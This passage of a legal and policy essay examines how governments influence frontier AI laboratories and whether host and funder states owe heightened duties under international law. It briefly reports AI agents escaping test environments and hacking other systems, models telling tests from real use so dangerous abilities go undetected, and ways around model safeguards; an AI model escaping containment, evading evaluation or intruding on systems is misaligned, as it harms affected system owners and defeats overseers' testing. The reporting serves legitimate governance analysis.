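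On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the government's pressure changed the product for every user.

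According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic also agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It promised officials earlier access to new models, a share of its computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside government testers.

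Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, though it objected throughout. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and that this order did not meet that standard.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known case in which the United States used export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Soon afterwards, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access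 customer by customer".

The GPT-5.6 preview reached only about 20 vetted partners. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reports that the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in early July, after weeks of government testing. OpenAI received a request, not an order, but Anthropic's models were still under export controls at the time, so OpenAI's executives knew what the government could do if they refused. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, describe the two episodes together as a new level of government influence over AI.

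### What American law allows

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the order set up a voluntary scheme under which the government could have access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out.

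Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two of them. When it relented, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The United States has no general licensing system for models, but it can use export law to impose something similar on one company at a few hours' notice.

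Export law is an awkward tool for shutting down a model because it restricts only what reaches foreigners. That includes foreign nationals inside the United States, since American rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Fable 5 went offline for Americans too only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A laboratory that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so a similar order would be less disruptive if laboratories did this. Anthropic negotiated instead of litigating, so no court has ruled on how far the government's power extends.

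Neither Anthropic's case nor OpenAI's involved stopping a training run, the months of computation that produce a model. No federal statute expressly gives an official the power to stop one. But an order that bars foreign employees from working on a model could slow its development considerably, because the laboratories employ many foreign researchers.

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits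 on how fast capabilities grow. That second power comes closest to control over training. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

US state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose information. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law lets state officials veto a release, but officials can punish a company that hides an incident or ignores its own published framework, and what they learn may lead others to act.

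### The White House accord

The federal government has also asked companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Donald Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord contained four commitments and no dates. In early December, the companies accepted deadlines after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum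 internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not started work. The accord still gives the government some influence, because it has already persuaded rival companies to accept common dates within about ten weeks. Any company that misses a date will have to explain why to the administration that took Fable 5 offline.

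### The government as a customer

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling that summer. The Pentagon tried to use its influence as a customer by demanding changes to a product and by leaving when it did not get them.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, when negotiations failed. The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of defence contractors' work for the Pentagon.

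Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate legal provisions. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

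Anthropic had still not given way seven months after the designation. It had obeyed the export order on the day the order arrived, and the obvious explanation is that it could refuse a customer but could not lawfully refuse the order. It could also afford to lose the contract, having raised 150 times the contract's value, $30 billion, from investors in February 2026. The designation could do much more damage than the loss of the contract, since contractors had to consider whether they could keep using Claude at all.

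The Pentagon was also pushing for fewer restrictions on a model, whereas the Commerce Department's order led to tighter ones. Both departments belong to the same government, and neither episode would be a good guide to how that government would use its influence in another dispute.

Before it applied the label, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It did not carry out the threat. If a court accepted that the law covers AI models, the government could use it to settle a commercial disagreement by legal order.

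### Investors from the Gulf and elsewhere

Frontier laboratories need enormous amounts of capital, and state funds in the Gulf have some of the largest pools of it. The United Arab Emirates is the most active Gulf investor, mainly through MGX, a technology investor that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round that October and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. The companies did not publish how much MGX invested in either round.

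Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, bought nearly $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares in March 2024 from the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The Qatar Investment Authority invested an undisclosed amount in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and has also invested in xAI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that a Gulf fund has a board seat or any right to approve model releases.

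American law gives foreign state funds a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. A fund that buys shares without any of these rights avoids much of that scrutiny. The United States, as the host state, therefore limits how much influence other states can gain by investing.

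A passive investor can still have influence over a company that expects to need more money. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company. He proposed taking as much money as possible without granting other requests, and holding firm if the investors pressed. The memo is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the person the investors would pressure. It also suggests that a fund's influence depends more on the next funding round than on the shares it already has.

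MGX has a closer tie to OpenAI through Stargate, a plan announced in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. MGX was one of its four initial equity funders, along with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI. According to OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI has operational responsibility, so the state investor again supplies money while others run the project.

The US government does not own a stake in any leading laboratory. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. Puresource News, a little-known website, reports that Trump has expressed interest in discussing government stakes in major AI companies too, but this is weak evidence of a plan.

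### China and the United Kingdom as hosts

China has formal powers over model releases that the United States lacks. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can order corrections and suspend a service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

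The rules do not cover research that a company has not offered to the public, so they do not apply to training runs. But the Chinese government also influences laboratories informally. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. The training run failed repeatedly for technical reasons, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model. If the report is right, this is a rare example of a government affecting how a laboratory trained a model, although the government unintentionally slowed a company it wanted to help.

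The Chinese state also has formal influence through small stakes in companies. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. That gives the state more formal say in the subsidiary than Mubadala got in Anthropic from half a billion dollars of non-voting shares. Local governments have invested as well. In March 2025 state-linked investors in Hangzhou put more than a billion yuan (about $140 million) into Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, and investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu followed.

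The United Kingdom is a host too, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind's owner is American, and decisions about releasing Google's models can be made in California. The British government has relied mainly on expertise to influence laboratories. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' agreement, and Anthropic lists it among the organisations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before release. The institute can persuade a company to fix a serious flaw that its testers find, but it cannot order the company to delay a release.

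The National Security and Investment Act gives British ministers a firmer power, because it lets them block or impose conditions on takeovers of companies in sensitive sectors, including AI. This would matter if a foreign buyer wanted a British laboratory, but it is of very little use when the laboratory is about to release a model.

### Chips, electricity and land

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them in the United States, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments can therefore each affect laboratories that they neither host nor fund.

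The United States has used this power more than any other state. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and has changed the rules several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it was granting licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The controls have an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. But the controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from producing strong models. Anthropic found in tests that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5.

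Export restrictions work slowly because they limit what a company can buy next, while chips already in a data centre keep running. ASML has never shipped its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch government granted a licence for one in 2018 but let it lapse in 2019 under American pressure. The lack of these machines has held back Chinese chipmaking for years, but the Dutch government could not use its licensing power to stop a training run already under way.

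China can put pressure on its laboratories by restricting which chips they buy. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told the country's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. The American and Chinese governments thus both contributed to Chinese laboratories' shortage of American chips.

Electricity and land give governments a more local form of influence. American governments have so far used it mostly to help the laboratories build faster. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centres, and Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits. A government that controls a grid connection can also refuse or cut it. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that requires large new customers to be able to reduce their consumption when the grid is close to failing,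 though the law was written to prevent blackouts rather than to control AI.

Abu Dhabi offers American AI companies land and electricity. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster announced in May 2025, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. A government can physically disconnect a data centre on its territory, a much stronger power than any a minority shareholder has. But a company with most of its computing capacity elsewhere could move its work, and the chips in Abu Dhabi require American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

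### Access to customers

The European Union hosts few of the leading laboratories, but its AI Act covers any general-purpose model on its market of about 450 million people. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interfaces or source code, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

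The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over what happens inside a laboratory than over what the laboratory sells.

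An older case better shows how quickly a state can use market access to influence a laboratory. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. A medium-sized country had changed the product in about four weeks, although the changes concerned privacy and cost OpenAI little.

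Britain has similar influence through its Online Safety Act. In January 2026 the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after users made its chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised images of real people. Within days X announced new limits on Grok's image editing. Several other governments were also pressing the company, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so it is hard to say how much Ofcom contributed to the change.

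A laboratory that loses one market can still build its model. It can withhold the product there and release it elsewhere, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept multimodal versions of its Llama models out of the EU. The threat of losing a market works best when the market is large and the change a state demands is easy to make.

### A shareholder and a regulator compared

Suppose a laboratory in California plans to release a model next week, and the US and Emirati governments have both learned of a serious flaw in it. An Emirati fund owns a small non-voting stake in the company. The fund can call the chief executive, who will probably take the call. It can threaten to stay out of the next funding round, which might worry a company that needs money soon. It can also sell its shares, but that only changes who owns them and doesn't reduce the company's cash.

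The United States government can make a Californian laboratory take a model offline the same day, as it did with Fable 5. The European Union could keep the model out of its market, though this would probably take weeks, and the United Kingdom could offer to test it. China could do little beyond keeping the model out of China, but it could quickly suspend a Chinese laboratory's public service.

Stopping a training run would be harder for all of these states, because runs are private and a government would first have to know about one. A host state could search the premises or cut the power if its law allowed, but no government has publicly halted a frontier training run on safety grounds. The table shows the position in December 2026.

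| Government | Legal power | Money | Inputs | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong but improvised: export controls took two models offline within hours; no general licensing law | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each; pressure on Anthropic failed to change its terms | Controls exports of most advanced chips; helps with land and permits | Largest base for the American laboratories; a supply chain label can close defence work to one |
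| China | Strong over public releases: security assessment, filing and suspension; informal pressure on training | State funds and small stakes, some with a board seat | Steers laboratories towards domestic chips; controls power and land | Can keep foreign models out; domestic laboratories depend on its approval |
| European Union | Moderate: can evaluate, restrict or withdraw models on its market since August 2026 | Limited public funding, mostly for European computing | Dutch licences for chipmaking machines | Strong: fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
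| United Kingdom | Limited: testing by agreement; can block takeovers | Small public investments | Some computing, land and power | Moderate, through online safety law |
| United Arab Emirates | Weak over the laboratories, strong over data centres on its territory | Large stakes through state funds, with no announced board seats | Land, power and capital for Stargate UAE; depends on American chip licences | Weak: a small market |

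## Do host and funder states owe more? The argument step by step

Several governments can change what a frontier laboratory does, and a few can do it within hours. Whether they owe more than other governments because of this depends on an argument with five premises:

1. A binding duty to prevent covers the harm.
2. What that duty demands of a state rises with its capacity to influence.
3. Host states and funder states have more of this capacity than other states.
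4. They know, or should know, of a serious risk of the harm.
5. International law lets them act.

If all five are true, host and funder states must do more than others to prevent the harm. No court has ruled on this argument, which applies the 2007 judgment to an industry that hardly existed at the time.

Lawyers have defended parts of this argument. Coco and Dias's *Handle with Care* (2024) argues that international law, and not only ethics, requires states to exercise due diligence over the design, development and use of AI. They wrote it in July 2021, mainly about systems such as facial recognition, recommendation algorithms and autonomous weapons. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations partly by regulating the companies that supply computing power. Neither work is about states that host or fund frontier laboratories, so applying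 the capacity-to-influence test to them is a new step.

### More effort or a new duty

A "heightened" duty could mean that host states must do more under a duty that every state already has. In July 1995, Article I of the Genocide Convention bound Denmark as much as Serbia, but Serbia had to do far more because it supplied the army that attacked Srebrenica. "Heightened" could also mean that hosting or funding a laboratory gives a state a new duty that other states do not have.

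The 2007 judgment supports only the demand for more effort under existing duties. Under it, the more a state can influence events, the more an existing duty to prevent harm requires of it. If no rule obliges a state to prevent some harm, its influence over a laboratory does not create that obligation. A new duty would need its own source, such as a treaty on AI or a customary rule that states accept as law.

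The conclusion follows only if the same duty covers the harm, grows with influence and applies to the state in question. This is easy to miss when a different rule supports each premise. For example, the law on transboundary harm helps with premise 1 for many AI accidents, while the Genocide Convention helps with premise 2.

### Which duty covers the harm?

For genocide, premise 1 is secure, because the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates are all parties to the Convention. But the United States still objects to the view that the duty to prevent genocide applies abroad, and it, China and the UAE have reservations to Article IX. These reservations leave their duties intact, but the two leading host states and the most active Gulf funder will probably never have to answer this argument at the International Court of Justice. The United Kingdom has no such reservation,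 so it is the most exposed of the four to a case there.

For other harms, Coco and Dias rely mainly on two customary rules that they think apply to AI in general. The first, which they call the Corfu Channel principle, forbids a state to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. The second, the no-harm principle, requires a state to prevent significant transboundary harm, even from lawful activities. Harm is significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The principle also covers activities with only a small chance of causing a disaster.

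On their account, a state might break the no-harm principle if it let people on its territory direct AI-enabled disinformation at another country's population, use AI to copy private data abroad, or test robots that caused significant damage in another country.

The main objection is that the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm cover only activities with physical consequences. Coco and Dias reply that the rule is older than environmental law and grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They quote the Commission's rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to limit the topic to ecological questions. They also cite practice on less tangible harm, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people.

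This reply is only partly convincing. A rule can extend beyond ecology and still require a physical cause, and people who fear radiation or have to move away from it are reacting to a physical hazard, which disinformation is not. Coco and Dias also point to a 1936 convention on broadcasting, whose parties agreed to prevent transmissions from their territory that incite war. The convention shows that states can accept duties about information that crosses borders, but also that they wrote a special treaty when they wanted such a duty.

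Some AI harms, such as an explosion at a foreign power station, would clearly be physical. But a critic could still say that the hazardous activity took place at the power station, not at the laboratory that trained the model. Premise 1 is therefore strong for genocide, plausible for physical damage abroad and weak for most other harm.

### Influence over the users or over their supplier?

Paragraph 430 is the best support for premise 2. Coco and Dias find a similar idea in the laws of war. They think each state must try to prevent violations by private entities over which it has authority or "reasonable influence", including abroad. Their view depends on the wide reading of common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States rejects.

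Applying paragraph 430 to a laboratory raises a problem that the judges did not face. The International Court of Justice wrote there about influence over people "likely to commit, or already committing, genocide" and about links with "the main actors in the events". Paragraph 431 refers to means likely to deter those suspected of preparing the crime. Schabas (2025), in *Prevention of Genocide*, likewise describes Serbia's breach as a failure to put pressure on the forces preparing to commit genocide.

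A laboratory is usually not one of those people. It supplies a tool, often without knowing much about who uses it. The American government may have considerable power over a company in California and none over a foreign colonel who opened an account there under a false name. Serbia gave the Bosnian Serb army its supplies directly, so its power over the means and its influence over the killers came from the same relationship.

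The wording of paragraph 430 also suggests an answer, because it requires measures that "might have contributed to preventing the genocide" and doesn't limit them to measures addressed to the killers. Taking away a tool can affect what the killers do as surely as a warning can. If a private company were selling trucks to a militia that was preparing a massacre, few people would accept that the government of the company's country had no influence because it had never spoken to the militia.

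Later cases about arms exports support the same conclusion. A government that licenses exports often controls a private seller, which in turn supplies a foreign army. The International Court of Justice still recalled the duty to prevent genocide when it reminded Germany in 2024 of its obligations in supplying arms to Israel. In Al-Haq's case, the Dutch appeal judges also treated export licences as a possible means of prevention. Neither court explained how much influence a state has through a private supplier, so applying their reasoning to AI companies would still be new.

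A host state's influence would depend on its power over the laboratory, the laboratory's power over the user, and the user's need for the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account in minutes. Once it has published the model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run, it can do almost nothing about a particular user. In that case, the host state's best chance to act is before release, when it may not yet be clear who the dangerous users will be.

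The last link, the force's dependence on the model, also varies. A force that uses a model to translate documents can hire translators instead, but one that uses it to turn millions of phone records into lists of people to arrest may have no quick substitute. A government that supplies the model cannot escape the duty by saying that the force could switch to a rival's model, since that is the futility argument the Court rejected. But the less the force depends on the model, the less influence the government has through supplying it.

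### Hosts have the power, funders have less

Premise 3 is clearly true of the main host states, as the order against Fable 5 showed. It is much weaker for funders, because the Gulf funds have announced no formal say over releases.

A defender of the premise can answer that the Court counted links "of all other kinds", and that a laboratory which expects to need more money will listen to people who might supply it. That is probably right, and it means the UAE has more influence over these companies than a state with no investments in them. But it supports only a modest extra effort by the UAE, mostly asking firm questions about safety tests.

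Host states obviously have influence, but their duty may not depend on a test of influence. A host already has jurisdiction over the company, so the rules on harm from a state's territory apply to it. Coco and Dias add that the effort required under the Corfu Channel principle depends on the state's own capacity, and that every state must acquire the minimum government apparatus needed to meet the duty. So a rich host with expert agencies would have to do more than a poor one even if the Court had never decided Bosnia v. Serbia.

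So the 2007 test adds most for funders and suppliers abroad, which have no territorial duty over the laboratory. This weakens the argument, because these are mostly the states with the least influence. Suppliers of scarce equipment, such as the Netherlands, are a partial exception, though their influence works slowly. The UAE could disconnect a data centre quickly, but it would do so through its power over its own territory, not as an investor.

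The test does add to what hosts owe when the harm is genocide. Territorial rules mainly protect other states, while Article I protects the threatened group. If a government planned to use a foreign model to destroy a minority within its own borders, neighbouring states might suffer no damage. The laboratory's host would still have to act under the Convention, and its control over the company would require it to do more.

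### What governments know

Governments have good evidence that frontier models can be dangerous. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report, which has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries. Its second edition, published in February 2026, says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

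The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, had already reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Since then the American government has tested models for weeks before their release, and in June 2026 it acted on a specific report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A government that has read such a report can hardly claim that it didn't know about the flaw.

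Some states know much more than others, and they are not always the states with the most power. The British institute probably knows more about frontier models than most governments do, but it can't delay a release. A Gulf fund with non-voting shares may know little beyond what the company tells all its investors. The United States is unusual in having both detailed knowledge and the power to act on it.

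The main objection to premise 4 is that Article I requires a state to know of a serious risk *of genocide*. A test can show that a model can help make a weapon, but not who wants to use it or against whom. To reach the threshold in paragraph 431, a government would need both that evidence and signs that a particular force might want to destroy a protected group. In the case of Srebrenica, Belgrade knew about a particular army, a particular enclave and the hatred between the communities there.

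The no-harm principle has a lower threshold. On Coco and Dias's reading, the existence of a risk can be enough, and a state has to keep up with scientific developments that might reveal one. Citing the Commission, they add that the more serious the harm, the more care a state must take. The general warnings in the International AI Safety Report could therefore trigger a host state's duty to take precautions against a disaster such as an engineered epidemic, even if nobody had identified a suspect.

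Coco and Dias also suggest that, under the Corfu Channel principle, a state may have constructive knowledge of harm (it *should have known*) when someone uses an AI system in a situation it was not trained for, because AI systems are known to fail in such situations. Their example is a state that lets its companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognise.

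That test works for the narrow systems of 2021 but not for a general-purpose model, which constantly receives unfamiliar requests. If every unfamiliar use counted, host states would have constructive knowledge of almost any harm a model did, and the knowledge requirement would exclude almost nothing. A warning about a particular model or type of misuse is a better basis for constructive knowledge. The government's own testers, a company's incident report or a credible outside study could each put officials on notice.

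### What they may lawfully do

Premise 5 is the easiest to defend. A state may regulate companies on its own territory, and a state fund may refuse to invest or attach conditions to its money. The legal limits mostly affect funders. The UAE may ask a Californian company about its safety tests, but it may not send inspectors to California without American consent or break into the company's computers.

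Human rights law is the more serious limit for hosts. An order that shuts down a model used by millions of people restricts their access to information, so it should have a clear legal basis and go no further than necessary. Anthropic's complaint that the Fable 5 order did not come through a transparent statutory process therefore has some merit. But an objection to how a government acts doesn't show that it may do nothing, and a host that lacks suitable powers can pass a law to create them.

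The available measures are fairly ordinary. Coco and Dias list impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* is more specific. It concerns influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance that each fall below the threshold of a prohibited intervention but together limit another state's choices. Existing law tends to address such operations only after they have done damage, so Luo would have states intervene earlier, through the companies that rent out computing power. These companies can identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases.

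Under Luo's framework, how much a state should require of a provider would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the provider's knowledge, its control over the infrastructure, its leverage over the customer, and the means reasonably available. These factors closely resemble those in paragraph 430, except that the leverage belongs to a company rather than a state. Luo does not claim that providers themselves owe due diligence under international law, and would use the framework only where states already have such a duty. The framework therefore helps to explain what a state could reasonably do, which bears on premises 3 and 5, but it does not prove premise 1.

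### A model helps a force that is preparing genocide

Suppose a country's security forces are preparing to destroy an ethnic minority, and they use an American AI model, running on the laboratory's servers, to sort identity records, plan village raids and write propaganda. The propaganda has a close precedent in Myanmar.

The International Court of Justice examined what it called the "Facebook military network" in paragraphs 161 to 168 of its 2026 judgment. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) describes 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. The commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers. Thirty-six of the pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017, calling the Rohingya animals and presenting them as a threat to the survival of Buddhism.

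The Court treated the military's hate speech, including its use of Facebook, as part of the circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. Together with discriminatory laws, the campaign had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But the judges did not find that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide, because they were not satisfied that whoever wrote them had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or directly called for genocide.

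The Court had no jurisdiction over Facebook's owner, now called Meta, and nobody asked it to judge the United States, Facebook's host state. The judgment is therefore useful evidence of what a communications tool can contribute to a genocide, but it is not authority on what the state hosting the tool's supplier must do. Solomon cites Amnesty International's finding that the company ignored repeated warnings and that its algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya. Because those warnings went to the company, someone who wanted to hold the United States responsible would have to show what its officials knew, or should have known, at the time.

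In the hypothetical case, the Convention applies and all five premises could be true of the United States. Once the United States had good reason to suspect what the force was planning, it should at least have the laboratory close the accounts and preserve the records. It should also warn the United Nations and use any direct influence it has over the force's commanders. The duty would apply even if the propaganda were not criminal, because it depends on the risk of genocide and not on whether each tool is unlawful.

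The finding on incitement would matter if no genocide followed. Posts like those in Myanmar, which fell short of incitement, would not by themselves meet the condition for a breach in paragraph 431 of the 2007 judgment. A host that had ignored them would not be responsible unless a serious risk is now enough for a breach, as Pavlopoulos's account of the 2026 judgment may imply.

A funder state would have the same basic duty as every other party to the Convention. Its investment would give it another reason to press the laboratory's managers. Its diplomats might also have better contacts with the force than anyone in the company does, and those contacts could then matter far more than its shares. A government that trained the force's officers would owe more than one that owned a few per cent of the laboratory.

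States where a company has many users may also have some influence over it. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that hate speech against the Rohingya is surging in Southeast Asian countries where refugees live. It argues that governments must make technology platforms act, since the companies have cut back on moderating content. Those governments can threaten a platform's access to their markets, although they neither host nor fund it.

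Dangerous use would be harder to discover with AI models than it was with Facebook. The military's posts were public, so journalists, researchers and foreign officials could read them. Conversations with a model are usually private, so a host may learn about dangerous use only if the laboratory detects and reports it. That makes the kind of record-keeping and reporting that Luo proposes for computing companies quite important for premise 4. Such reporting would also conflict with users' privacy, so the duty to report would have to be narrow.

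### A catastrophe that nobody aimed at a group

Suppose a small group uses a model to design a pathogen and releases it, or an AI system causes a long power failure across several countries. Millions of people die. The group wanted to bring down governments, or had no motive anyone can identify, and it lacked the specific intent that genocide requires.

The Genocide Convention does not apply, however many people die, so Premise 1 has to rest on another rule. The only strong candidates depend on a state's territory, jurisdiction or control. For biological weapons, Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also requires each party to take any necessary measures to prevent their development within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The laboratory's host state would have a clear duty if the group built its weapon there, but a much less certain one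 if the group only asked the model for advice and worked in another country.

Coco and Dias would rely on the no-harm principle. They argue that for dangerous applications, such as AI that controls power systems in nuclear facilities, even the slightest chance of malfunction obliges states to take the utmost care. Their argument supports strict duties for a host, including serious testing before release. A critic would reply that training and selling a general-purpose model is not itself an activity with harmful physical consequences. That reply is weaker if official tests have already shown that this model can help novices make a weapon, because the path from the model to the harm is then foreseeable. But foreseeability alone does not make a software company's work a hazardous activity under the 2001 articles.

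A funder abroad would have no comparable duty. Even if it owned a tenth of the laboratory and knew about the danger, existing law would probably not require it to use its influence unless the company was under its jurisdiction or control. A state must therefore act if it has influence over people abroad who are planning to kill a few thousand members of a minority, but may owe nothing if it funds a foreign company whose product might kill millions. This is hard to defend morally, but it follows from how narrowly states defined genocide and how rarely they have accepted duties about harm outside their territory.

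This result might not follow if every serious danger to life created a duty based on influence, but paragraph 429 expressly left that question open, and states have so far shown few signs of accepting such a rule. "Heightened" would then have to mean a new duty for funders, which the 2007 judgment cannot supply.

### Agents that entered other people's systems

Nobody has suggested that the agent escapes Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were connected to genocide, so Article I is irrelevant to them. But the main difficulty with premise 2 does not arise here, because each laboratory's own agents did the damage during its own tests, rather than someone else doing it with a tool the laboratory had supplied. A host state that can influence the laboratory can therefore directly influence the source of the harm.

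The argument thus has a different weakness in each case. When a model helps a force that is preparing genocide, the state clearly has a duty to prevent it, but its influence over the perpetrators is indirect, through a supplier. When a laboratory's own agents break into someone's computers, the state has influence over the laboratory itself, but the duty to prevent genocide, which demands more of states with more influence over others, does not apply.

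A host state might still have broken another rule. If the agents entered systems abroad, Coco and Dias's two principles could apply, since neither requires intent to cause harm. If every affected system was in the laboratory's own country, the harm would not be transboundary and domestic law would govern the incident.

The Corfu Channel principle requires an act contrary to another *state's* rights, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion into a private company's computers is enough. The no-harm principle requires significant harm, so a brief intrusion that damaged nothing might not count. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaks the no-harm principle only when it fails to compensate for the damage. On that view, a host could avoid a breach by ensuring that the victims were compensated, at least if the losses were small.

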